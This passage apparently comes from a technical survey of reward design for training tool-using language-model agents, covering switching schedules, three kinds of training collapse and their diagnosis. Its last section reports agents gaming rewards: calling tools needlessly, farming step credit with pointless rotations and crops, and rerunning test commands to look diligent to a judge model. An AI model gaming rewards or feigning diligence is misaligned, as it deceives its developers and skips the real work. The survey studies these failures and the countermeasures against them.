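A coverage reward is less practical with many tools, since trying them all would take too long. In *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent 22 forensic tools, which look for traces such as inconsistent compression or noise. Before training, they ran every tool on each forged image and ranked the tools by how well each one picked out the altered region.

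Early in reinforcement learning, the software sometimes replaces the agent's chosen tool with a better one without telling the agent. It also changes the tool's name in the agent's output, so if the attempt goes well, training reinforces the better choice. The agent can then learn from a call it would rarely have tried itself.

The amount of help for attempt i in a group of eight is

λ = (8 − i)/7 × 1/(1 + exp(5(t − 0.5))),

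taking t as the fraction of training completed. If λ is at least 0.7, the agent gets one of the three best tools for that image. Between 0.3 and 0.7 it gets one ranked fourth to seventh, and below 0.3 it keeps its own choice. At the start, two of the eight attempts therefore get a top-three tool, three get a middling one and three keep their own. Halfway through, only three attempts get any help, and after about two-thirds of training none do. The mixture gives GRPO good and bad choices to compare within each group.

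| Training | Top-three tool chosen | F1 for detecting forged images |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 41.8% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without substitution | 38.6% | 75.6% |
| Constant substitution | 63.4% | 77.3% |
| Substitution that fades | 72.0% | 78.5% |

Without substitution, tool choice got slightly worse during reinforcement learning. According to the researchers, failed attempts discouraged the agent from varying its choices until it relied on a few general-purpose tools. Their results also include a case in which a tool lowers performance before improving it. With randomly chosen tools, F1 was 72.6%, compared with 75.1% without tools, because the agent treated irrelevant output as evidence.

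Most of the improvement in tool choice came from providing help at all, and fading that help added another 8.6 points. The reward's small bonus for choosing a top-three tool explains little of the result. When the researchers removed the whole reward for reasoning quality, including that bonus, the agent still chose a top-three tool 70.4% of the time. Fading had a much smaller effect on the final task, adding 1.2 points of F1 over constant help.

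### What should trigger the change?

ToolsRL changes its reward after a fixed number of steps, and Wu and colleagues change theirs after a fixed number of epochs. This is simple, but the right moment may differ between models. A model that learns slowly could lose its tool reward before it can crop accurately, while one that learns quickly could keep the reward for a hundred steps too long and develop a rigid habit from a useful skill.

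*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gradually lowers the weight on correct format from 3 to 2 over training while raising the weight on correct calls from 2 to 3. The schedule is still fixed, though, and the format weight has no effect once every attempt in a group has the right format.

The other option is to adjust the reward to what the agent can currently do. Proof-of-Use and EAPO already do this by tying part of the reward to the agent's accuracy. EAPO penalizes extra tool calls more strictly as the agent improves, and the timing differs for each question.

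However, accuracy can be a poor measure of how well an agent uses tools. An agent that learns to answer more questions from memory would face EAPO's stricter penalty even if it still searched badly. A measure such as the share of top-three tools in the forgery study would be a better trigger for the penalty, but it requires the developer to know which tools are good. The developer would also need to check that some attempts still make fewer calls than others, so that a later penalty can reinforce them.

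### Is it the schedule or the rewards?

To show that a schedule helps, a study needs a control in which the same reward terms have constant weights. Otherwise, the benefit may come from the terms themselves.

| Method | What changes the reward or help | Unchanging versions for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RadAgent | Step 90 | Early reward throughout, late reward throughout |
| ToolsRL | End of a 200-step stage | Accuracy reward alone, both rewards together |
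| Wu and colleagues | Two changes, after set numbers of epochs | Each of the three rewards throughout |
| AgentGL | End of the exploration stage's data | Each stage alone, but not both rewards together |
| Forgery detection | Help that fades around the halfway point | No help, constant help |
| ResT | Weights that shift gradually | Constant weights |
| Fission-GRPO | Weights that shift gradually | None |

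*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) most directly compares changing weights with constant ones. The weights set how strongly training adjusts each part of the agent's output. Over time, the method reduces the weight on text that marks the format and increases the weight on reasoning and the values passed to tools. Holding the weights constant lowered accuracy on API-Bank from 65.0% to 61.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 68.7% to 67.8% at 4 billion and from 70.7% to 65.8% at 8 billion.

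Another ResT ablation casts doubt on these differences. ResT also multiplies the whole reward by a factor that shrinks during training. Since the factor is the same for every attempt in a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation should cancel it almost completely. Yet removing it lowered the largest model's accuracy by 6.5 points, more than removing the changing weights did. Either the code differs from the published formula or gaps of this size can arise between similar runs.

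None of these studies varies the switching time while keeping everything else the same. Sun and colleagues come closest. They warn that stable results in AgentGL's efficiency stage depend critically on how the data is divided between stages, but they do not report results for different divisions.

The studies also support different schedules. ToolsRL and the forgery detector guide the agent closely at first and give it more freedom later, which is almost the reverse of exploring first and adding constraints later. Their large gains are good evidence for early help with tools that an agent uses badly or ignores. Only RadAgent and AgentGL push the agent towards more disciplined tool use in a later stage, and neither separates the effect of timing from that of the other changes made at the switch. Training RadAgent four times, introducing the judge at step 30, 60, 90 or 120 and keeping all other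 weights constant, would test the effect of timing.

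## When does training collapse, and is the reward to blame?

Researchers use the word "collapse" for at least three different events. In *tool-use collapse*, the agent almost stops calling tools. In a *loss of variety*, its attempts at a task become so alike that training has little left to compare. In *structural collapse*, the agent still tries to call tools, but its calls no longer follow a format that the software can read. (RadAgent's run without a judge fits none of these, since that agent kept calling tools and only dropped its checklist.)

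Penalties on tool calls can cause the first of these, but tool use also disappears in some runs that have no such penalty.

### How large a charge stops an agent from calling tools?

As in the earlier search example, a tool call raises the average reward only if its gain in accuracy exceeds its penalty. If an agent answers 60% of questions correctly without a tool and 65% with one call, a penalty of 0.1 per call reduces the average reward for using the tool to 0.55, compared with 0.60 for answering directly, so the best policy never uses the tool.

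Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, prove a version of this condition for an agent that answers questions about live video. The agent starts with the four most recent frames. It can answer at once, zoom in on recent frames, recall earlier footage or wait for more. A wrong answer costs η instead of earning nothing, which makes accuracy more valuable. Every tool then earns less than a direct answer if

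largest gain in accuracy from any tool < smallest charge for any tool / (1 + η).

They also calculate how the update responds. Let π₀ be the share of attempts that answer directly, and let D be how much higher the average reward is for a direct answer than for an attempt with a tool. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is −π₀D for a tool attempt and (1 − π₀)D for a direct answer. In the example, D is 0.05, so when three-quarters of attempts answer directly, these averages are −0.0375 and +0.0125. As tool calls become rarer, the average advantage of a tool attempt approaches −0.05. The decline in tool use slows because there are fewer calls left to discourage, but it doesn't reverse.

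### Why a tiny charge can be enough

A very small penalty per tool call can be less safe than the break-even calculation suggests. When every attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels out the size of the penalty. Four correct attempts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty per call is 0.01 or 0.5.

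Without the division by the standard deviation, a penalty of 0.01 per call would give advantages of +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015. At 0.5 per call they would be fifty times larger, so the developer's choice of penalty would matter again.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can even make GRPO discourage a tool that easily passes the break-even test. Suppose a tool raises accuracy on an easy question from 90% to 98%, with a penalty of 0.01 per call, so the expected reward is 0.97 with the tool and 0.90 without it. In a group of eight, four attempts use the tool and four don't. All eight succeed in about 61% of such groups. Their rewards then differ only by the penalty, and each tool attempt gets an advantage of −1. In another 27% of groups, the only failure is a single attempt without the tool. Each tool attempt's advantage is then only +0.36, because the one failure accounts for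 most of the spread in rewards. Averaged over all groups, a tool attempt has an advantage of about −0.5, so training discourages the tool. Without the division, the average is +0.035 and training encourages it.

The problem is mostly confined to easy questions. If the tool raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, all eight attempts succeed in only 2% of groups, and correctness determines nearly all of the update. But an agent that learns to avoid a tool on easy questions may also avoid it on hard ones. Besides dropping the division, a developer can allow some calls without penalty, like the budget with a margin in *Synthesize and Reward*. Attempts within the allowance then earn equal rewards, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them.

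### Was the charge to blame in the video agent?

Li and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation and use only a small penalty, but their agent still stopped using one of its tools under ordinary training. They address this with a *utility reward* for helpful evidence. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of the correct answer before and after the tool returns its result, and the reward is the rise in log-probability per answer token, limited to between 0 and 1. The agent receives it only if its final answer is right and its stated reason fits the tool, such as mentioning blur before zooming in.

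If the probability of a one-token answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its log-probability rises by ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. With a weight of 0.65, that adds 0.26 to the reward, while the penalty subtracts at most 0.03. The next table shows the effect on OVO-Bench, a test of questions about live video.

| Model | Training | Queries with a zoom | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 0.06% | 55.4% |
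| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Without utility reward | 0.00% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With utility reward | 12.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 25.6% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Without utility reward | 15.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | With utility reward | 25.8% | 67.9% |

The utility reward added about 5 points of accuracy for both models, far more than the variation of about 0.3 points between repeated runs of the smaller one. Without it, reinforcement learning left both models less accurate than fine-tuning on examples alone, which had reached 59.1% and 64.1%.

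It is less clear that the smaller model's tool use collapsed. Before training, it used the zoom tool on just one of 1,640 queries, so training may have failed to increase its tool use rather than reduced it. The larger model's tool use did decline, but only from about a quarter of queries to 15%.

The charge alone is also unlikely to have caused the collapse. With a charge of at most 0.03 and a penalty of 0.5 for wrong answers, zooming increases the expected reward if it raises accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. In the fully trained smaller model, enabling the zoom tool alone raised accuracy on questions about the current scene from 55.6% to 66.3%, more than five times the gain needed to offset the charge. Early in training, when the agent zoomed badly, the gain may have been below 2 points. Li and colleagues did not train a version with neither the charge nor the utility reward,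 which would have shown whether the charge mattered.

The proof also covers a reward that includes a usefulness bonus for only one tool. If recalling old footage earns a bonus and zooming does not, recall gets the higher reward whenever the two are about equally accurate and resource-intensive. An agent can then stop using one of its tools while its overall rate of tool calls stays healthy, so developers need to track each tool separately.

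### Fewer calls without any charge

A reward can discourage tool calls even if it has no penalty for making them. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a small model to score every tool call. A call counts as good if it is necessary and well made. They added these scores to the outcome reward, expecting better calls, but the agent learned to make fewer calls.

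The cause was the comparison group, because at first they normalised all the scores in a GRPO group together. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so a long attempt contains more below-average scores. Suppose attempt A makes one call that scores 0.9, and attempt B makes three that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The four scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.17. After normalisation, both first calls get +0.90, while B's second and third get −0.30 and −1.51. Each piece of text also receives the sum of the normalised scores that come after it, so B's decision to make a second call carries about −1.81, a penalty A avoided by stopping after one call.

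Ma and colleagues fixed the problem by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. In the example, the first calls tie and B's later calls have nothing to be compared with, so none of them is penalised. Across seven sets of questions, the agent averaged 2.72 calls per question and 42.5% accuracy with this change, compared with 2.36 calls and 41.2% without it. The original version therefore led to 13% fewer calls, which is far from a collapse, though the same bias could do more harm in longer tasks.

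The number of calls also depends on what the score measures. Scoring only the quality of each call gives the agent a reason to make more good calls. In a test with PPO, an agent scored this way made 3.96 calls per question, out of a maximum of five, with an average accuracy of 31.1%. Scoring only whether calls were necessary gave 2.82 calls and 32.3% accuracy, while scoring both gave 2.75 calls and 34.9%.

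### When tool use disappears and accuracy rises

Kim and colleagues found the clearest collapse in tool use, even though their reward did not penalize tool calls. They further trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to zoom in on images, on 1,200 questions about the spatial positions of objects. They rewarded only the final answer. They did not count attempts that ran out of turns as failures, so the training did not indirectly penalize long attempts either.

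The share of attempts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to about 2% within 80 steps. Meanwhile, accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of 5,250 such questions, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. The researchers then trained four other versions.

| Training | Attempts with a zoom at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | About 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
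| Bonus for right answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Encouragement of varied output | About 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied output, with the tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The bonus pushed tool use to the opposite extreme, for a gain of 0.7 points. When every attempt in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a bonus just as it magnifies a penalty, which helps explain this result. Even a bonus that stopped once enough attempts used the tool drove the rate of tool use to nearly 100% within 20 steps.

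The agent trained with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one trained on answers alone, but its crops overlapped just as much, so more zooming did not mean seeing more of the image. In one example, the agent kept cropping a man's upper body when the question was about what he was facing.

To encourage variety, Kim and colleagues added a term that rewards entropy. A small fixed weight had no effect, while a large one made the agent mix languages or repeat itself endlessly. They therefore let the weight grow only when entropy fell below a target. The agent then looked at more of the image, and the average overlap between crops fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

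They describe the tool as scaffolding, meaning that zooming early in training helps the model learn even if it later stops zooming. Two results support this. Encouraging entropy did not help when they banned the tool, and encouraging it for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5%. Without the entropy term, the case for scaffolding is much weaker, because it rests on the 1.1-point difference between the ordinary run and the run with the ban. Part of the entropy run's advantage may also come from how they scored it, since its 62.9% is the best result at any point in training, whereas the answer-only figure is the level at which accuracy settled.

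The pattern itself seems robust. On a larger set of 6,000 questions, tool use also fell from about 40% to nearly zero. With a different model, several visual tools and medical images, the answer-only reward and the entropy term both reduced tool use, while the bonus increased it. Accuracy there was 46.3% with the answer-only reward, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term.

Kim and colleagues suspect that tool use fell even without a penalty on calls because training favours direct answers, since they are shorter and vary less, but they say they have not established the cause. The small gain from zooming every time suggests a simpler reason. If a call barely improves the answer, even a slight disadvantage, such as an occasional misleading crop, makes direct answers the better choice.

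Low tool use is therefore not always a fault. This agent lost little by giving up its tool, whereas Li and colleagues' agent lost several points by never zooming. A developer can tell these cases apart by training a version that must use the tool and checking whether its accuracy improves. But if users need the tool's output as evidence, an accurate answer without it is still a failure, and rewarding only accuracy will not prevent that.

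### When all the attempts look alike

An agent can lose variety in what it writes or in the rewards it earns. *RAGEN* (2025) named the first problem the "Echo Trap", in which a model that trains on its own attempts starts to reuse the same memorised reasoning and eventually performs worse. In a simple gambling game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, agents improved at first and then collapsed.

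Which algorithm was more stable depended on the task. In those two games, PPO collapsed later than GRPO, probably because it uses a second model to estimate the expected reward, which gives steadier feedback. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a grid-crossing game where the expected reward is hard to estimate. Both succeeded on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Under GRPO, a loss of variety in the attempts can stop learning altogether, since equal rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, work out how often this happens after an agent has learned to imitate perfect examples. If the agent takes the example's action with a probability of at least e^(−ε) at each of T steps, all G attempts in a group are identical with a probability of at least

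e^(−GTε).

Consider an agent that makes eight attempts per group at a ten-step task. If it follows the example 99% of the time at each step, all eight attempts are identical in 45% of groups. If it follows the example 99.9% of the time, they are identical in 92% of groups.

In this proof, however, the identical attempts are all correct, so the agent has little left to learn from them. Identical attempts are harmful when the agent repeats the same mistake eight times. The arithmetic is the same, but the proof's assumption that the agent closely follows perfect examples no longer holds. The agents that Zhong and colleagues trained this way solved fewer than half of the test tasks.

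Their remedy is to create variety on purpose. They fine-tune the model on both successful and failed attempts, each with a label saying which it is. During reinforcement learning, they give the attempts in a group different labels, so that some aim to succeed and others imitate failures. When the agent is in use, it always gets the label for success. If a share p of attempts gets that label, and it raises the average reward by δ, the expected variance of the rewards in a group is at least

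((G − 1) / G) × p(1 − p) × δ².

If four of eight attempts are labelled for success, and the success rates under the two labels are 80% and 20%, this is 7/8 × 0.25 × 0.36 ≈ 0.08.

The table shows the results on 80 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Entropy and spread come from the last 70 steps of the Qwen runs. Spread is the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group.

| Fine-tuning data | Labels during RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Entropy | Spread |
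|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | No | 48.8% | 35.0% | 0.216 | 3.22 |
| Successes only | Yes | 46.3% | 35.0% | 0.317 | 3.51 |
| Successes and failures | No | 73.8% | 46.3% | 0.066 | 3.46 |
| Successes and failures | Yes | 85.0% | 48.8% | 0.037 | 3.58 |

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning used any labels. Adding failures to the fine-tuning data raised Qwen's score by 25 points, and the labels then added another 11 points (nine tasks). For Llama, the labels added only two tasks.

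Zhong and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied rewards, but the spread of rewards only weakly supports this. It was slightly higher in the second run than in the third, yet the third run scored 27.5 points higher. The model may instead have learned more from seeing failures, much as Yu's agent learned to follow rules from examples of violations.

The entropy column is more useful. The two weakest agents had the highest entropy, while the best had the lowest because the labels produced different attempts without making the agent more random. Low entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of trouble, and a developer should also watch how often all the rewards in a group are equal. Kim and colleagues' algorithm discards such groups and samples new ones, and they ended training when it had to do so more than ten times in one step.

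If an agent's attempts differ but their outcomes don't, a shaping term can restore the learning signal. The whole update then depends on that term, so it matters which behavior the term rewards. If every attempt fails, rewarding completed steps can still help the agent learn, whereas penalizing tool calls would only teach it to call fewer tools. If the attempts are identical, no reward can distinguish them, and the developer has to change how the agent samples or what it learned beforehand.

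### When the calls stop working

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, describe a more dramatic failure. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 BFCL tasks with GRPO. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it left the system in the right state and its calls matched the reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The Qwen2.5 model's reward dropped suddenly during training, and by the end the model solved no test tasks.

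The researchers traced the failure to *control tokens*, the special markers that show where a tool call starts or where the agent's turn ends. At first, the agent kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate, but then stray markers began to appear in the replies. Eventually, most of its output consisted of a marker that opens a tool call followed by one that ends the turn, with no call in between.

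The collapsed model seems to have kept its skill at making single tool calls. Hao and colleagues tested it on ACEBench, a different benchmark with its own format for tool calls, where it scored 24.8%, almost the same as the untrained model's 26.0%. When they presented ACEBench tasks in the format used for training, the collapsed model scored zero and the untrained one 31.6%, so the damage depended on the format. However, no version of the model solved any multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's own format, so these results don't show whether the skill of making calls over several turns survived.

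They then tried several ways of adding correct examples to training. The table gives success rates in per cent. Both ACEBench columns are for Qwen2.5.

| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
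| GRPO with a correct attempt in each group | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| GRPO with hints in some attempts | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| GRPO alternating with corrections | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Corrections plus written reflections | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Three methods improved both models: fine-tuning on examples alone, and the two that alternate between GRPO and fine-tuning. After each stretch of GRPO, those two fine-tune the model on correct solutions to the tasks where all its attempts failed. The second also fine-tunes it on a larger model's written analysis of its attempts. Putting correct attempts or hints into the GRPO groups did not work, probably because the model was learning from text it would rarely have written itself.

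These remedies made the agent depend more on the training format. With reflections, Qwen2.5 scored 12.0% in ACEBench's own format, less than half of the untrained model's score. Fine-tuning on examples alone reduced that score to zero. No trained version beat the untrained model on either ACEBench test, so a developer who expects the agent to encounter new tools or formats would sacrifice a lot of performance for stable training.

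Qwen3 collapsed even when GRPO followed fine-tuning. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the data used in the two stages. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning in a marked section before it answers. The reinforcement learning prompts included an empty reasoning section, but the fine-tuning examples had no such section. A separate comparison of training with and without this section supports their explanation. If they are right, the remedy is to use the same format in both stages rather than change the reward.

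### Did the reward break the format?

Hao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning strengthened certain markers too much because nothing in training protected the format. Their evidence shows that the markers spread as performance fell, but not why. A direct test would be to leave the markers out of the update and see whether training stays stable.

The right-or-wrong reward probably made the collapse worse. An agent that succeeds 3.5% of the time has at least one success in only about a quarter of groups of eight attempts, so it learns nothing about the task or the format from most groups. The penalty for moving away from the original model may also have been too weak, with a weight of only 0.0001 compared with the 0.02 that Li and colleagues used. Hao and colleagues did not vary this weight, so its role is unknown.

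They also did not try a reward for correct formatting, the obvious change to make. *ToolSciVer* uses a graded penalty for malformed turns and failed calls. It deducts 0.20 for the first malformed turn and 0.10 for each further one, and 0.30 for the first call that fails to run and 0.15 for each further one. It deducts another 0.40 if the agent makes any such error and never reaches a valid answer. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward, so a single malformed turn lowers the total by just 0.02.

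Even a penalty this small can protect the format under GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts at a task give the wrong answer, and two of them each contain one malformed turn. Ignoring other terms, the six clean attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the two malformed ones get −1.73. But if all eight contain the same error, the penalty cancels out, so it has to be in place before the format breaks down in every attempt.

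A penalty for malformed calls can teach an agent to avoid tools, because an agent that makes no calls never incurs it. If one call in ten is malformed, the penalty lowers the average reward per call by a tenth of its size, which can be enough to suppress tool use on easy questions. Broken calls can also lead to tool-use collapse, as they did in FaithEyes when its tool reward required a right answer.

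### Telling the collapses apart

A developer can usually distinguish the three by logging a few numbers during training.

| Measure | Tool-use collapse | Loss of variety | Structural collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts with a tool call | Falls to nearly zero | Can settle at any level | Appears to fall if the log counts only valid calls |
| Variance of rewards within groups | Can stay normal | Falls to nearly zero | Falls to nearly zero once every attempt fails |
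| Share of calls that are valid | Can stay high | Can stay high | Falls |
| Accuracy | Can rise or fall | Stops improving, may later fall | Drops sharply |
| What a change of reward can do | Remove or soften the charge, or reward useful evidence | Separate attempts that differ, but not identical ones | Penalise malformed calls early on |
| What else may help | More training tasks that need the tool | More varied sampling or fine-tuning data | Correct examples, and one format throughout |

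The share of valid calls is the best measure to check first, because a broken format distorts the others. If a log counts only valid calls, tool use will appear to fall when the format breaks, and a group in which every attempt fails has no variance in reward. Structural collapse can therefore look like either of the other two kinds of collapse.

If the calls are valid but tool use has fallen, the developer should look at the reward on easy questions, where a tiny penalty for calling the tool does the most damage. Removing the penalty for a short run, with everything else unchanged, would show whether it is the cause. If tool use keeps falling, the tool may not improve the answers, or the agent may not yet use it well. A larger bonus for calling the tool is then the wrong response, because it can make the agent call the tool every time without learning where to look.

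## How do agents game rewards for tool use?

Reward gaming means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A bonus for calling a tool is easy to game. One agent with a zoom tool learned to use it in every attempt, but its accuracy barely improved. Agents have also gamed credit for individual steps and the verdicts of judge models.

### Bonuses for calling tools

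Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a model to compare two long answers and pick the better one. Before deciding, it can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. Its reward is

R = correct + gate × λ × R_tool,

where "correct" is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, R_tool scores whether the model used suitable tools, and λ is 0.5. The gate is 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers then changed only the tool term.

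| Tool term | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The model avoided searching, answered directly and became less accurate |
| Paid whether or not the choice was right | The model searched too much, in training and in testing |
| Paid only for a right choice, λ = 0.5 | 86.9% accuracy |
| Paid only for a right choice, λ = 1 | 89.6% accuracy |

This is close to a controlled test of gating, and the gate mattered far more than the weight. The gap between the two gated versions was not statistically significant. (The main results give 91.3% for the same model, so the ablation probably used separate runs.)

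Without a tool reward, the model probably avoided searching because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Excessive searching is also easy to explain under GRPO. Suppose all five attempts at a comparison give the wrong answer, but three of them used a suitable tool. Without the gate, those three earn 0.5 and the others earn 0, which gives advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. A group with three right answers and two wrong ones would get the same advantages. So when every answer is wrong, the ungated reward reinforces searching as strongly as GRPO reinforces right answers in that mixed group.

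Gating the bonus on a correct answer reduces the incentive to search only for the bonus, but does not remove it. A model that runs a suitable search, ignores the result and guesses still earns the bonus half the time, for an average of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because the gate does not check whether the search led to the right answer.

Ma and colleagues, who separated the effects of a zoom tool from other improvements, gave Qwen2.5-VL a bonus of 0.1 when it called the tool and answered correctly. The model then called the tool much more often, both on questions it could answer unaided and on questions it could not. More calls corrected a wrong answer, but more also spoiled a right one.

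### Capping the bonus

Sometimes a developer does want more calls. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, trained an agent to use a search engine that can miss the right page if the query uses the wrong name or keyword, so the agent often has to rephrase its query many times. A judge model grades the answer y as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is R_acc = 0.9y. The bonus for N tool calls is

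R_effort = min(0.005N, 0.15) × R_acc.

The table adds the two terms, leaving out penalties and a final clipping of the total.

| Tool calls | Fully correct (y = 1) | Partly correct (y = 0.5) | Incorrect (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.473 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.035 | 0.518 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.035 | 0.518 | 0 |

The bonus stops growing after 30 calls. It can never lift an answer above one with a higher grade, because a partly correct answer with the maximum bonus scores 0.518, less than the 0.675 a mostly correct answer scores without any calls.

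LexiHorizon normalises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, so when every attempt in a group is fully correct, even small differences in the bonus can be magnified. Limiting the bonus to 0.15 therefore offers little protection in this case. The limit of 30 calls matters more, because attempts with 30 and 60 calls earn the same reward, which leaves no difference to magnify.

The agent could still pad its searches up to that limit. Repeating content is a poor way to do it, because each detected repetition lowers the reward by 0.05, about as much as 11 calls add in a fully correct attempt. But searches for new, pointless content carry no penalty.

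In testing, the trained agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, well past the point where the bonus stops. A version trained with the same bonus kept every old search result in its context and averaged only 29.5 calls, so the difference came from how the agent managed its context. Nong and colleagues did not compare these agents with one trained without the bonus, so their results don't show how much the bonus encouraged searching or whether the gate and cap prevented gaming.

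### Credit for making the right calls

A reward for covering a reference list of calls also encourages extra calls if nothing penalizes them, as with the coverage term in *Synthesize and Reward*.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reward gaming with Qwen2.5-7B and a set of chemistry tools. The questions need 3.15 tool calls on average. When the agent was rewarded for recall, the share of reference calls that it made, it averaged 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. Recall reached 98%, but in 97% of attempts the agent used up its budget without giving an answer.

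The researchers then replaced recall with F1, which also counts precision and so falls when an agent makes extra calls. An agent that makes 18 calls, including all three reference calls, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/18, so its F1 is only 0.29. With each of the three versions of the reward that included a precision term, agents made about 3.1 calls per question and finished every attempt.

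Two of those three versions did not use the final answer, so gating was not necessary to stop the agent from calling every tool. But the precision term, like ToolRL's reward, depends on a good reference list.

### Farming step rewards

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave more detailed credit for tool use in *Thinking with Programming Vision*. Their agent, CodeVision, writes code to rotate, flip, crop or otherwise edit an image before answering a question about it. Each training image has a list of required tools. The agent earns a one-time reward for each required rotation or flip. It earns credit for a crop when it overlaps the target region better than the agent's best attempt so far.

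The agent gamed this reward in several ways. It kept cropping for tiny improvements after it could already answer the question. It rotated images that were already upright, and it tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn to make sure it included the required one. In one published example, the agent immediately turned the image upright, then kept rotating it until it was no longer upright, and failed the task.

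Rewarding only improvement limits the total reward for crops, because repeating a crop adds nothing to it. But another crop can't lower that total, so the agent has no reason to stop cropping.

Guo and colleagues added three penalties, each with a weight of 0.5:

- using more than one tool turn beyond the number required
- giving a right answer after a crop that almost entirely missed the target
- rotating or flipping an image that needed no tools

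Suppose an image needs one of three rotations and the agent cannot tell which. Ignoring the other reward terms, one try earns 0.33 on average, two tries earn 0.67, and all three earn 1. The turn penalty lowers the reward for three tries to 0.5, so two tries are the best choice. The agent can therefore recover from one mistake but gains nothing by trying all three.

The next table shows accuracy on V\* and on MVToolBench, a test in which the agent has to turn an image the right way and then find very small text.

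| Training | V\* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 18.1% |
| Full reward | 83.7% | 60.1% |
| Without step rewards | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Without penalties | 71.2% | 55.9% |

On V\*, the agent trained with step rewards but no penalties did worse than the untrained model. On MVToolBench, it still did better than the agent trained without step rewards, probably because that test requires the tools that the step rewards encourage. So whether step rewards without penalties are worse than no step rewards depends on how much the task requires the rewarded steps.

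### Looking diligent to a judge

A judge model can assess things that a simple formula can't, but the agent may learn to produce what the judge scores highly. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that fix software and operate a computer terminal. The agent first writes a plan with several stages. The researchers express the conditions for each stage in Lean, a language for checking proofs. Programs check some conditions, and a language model judges the rest.

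One such condition asks for repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result. An agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. To prevent this, the researchers added programmed checks that can only subtract from the reward. The checks flag

- the third run in a row of the same command
- commands that only wait or do nothing
- commands that only display fixed text
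- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the end that take no action
- running a command again within a stage when nothing has changed

They tested the checks by training Qwen3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent solved 56.0% with the checks and 49.4% without them. Without the checks, repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the untrained model's level, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with them. The untrained model solved 44.0%, so gaming reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it.

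Wang and colleagues also limited the judge's influence on the reward. The outcome is worth +1 or −1, and the judge's verdict on a stage adds or subtracts 0.5 if the task succeeded and 0.2 if it failed. A flagged step can earn at most −1. They used the judge and the checks only in groups where every attempt failed or at least 75% succeeded, because the outcome alone gives a less stable signal in those groups.

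| Step | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage approved, step not flagged | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Stage approved, step flagged | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Stage rejected, step not flagged | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Stage rejected, step flagged | −1.0 | −1.2 |

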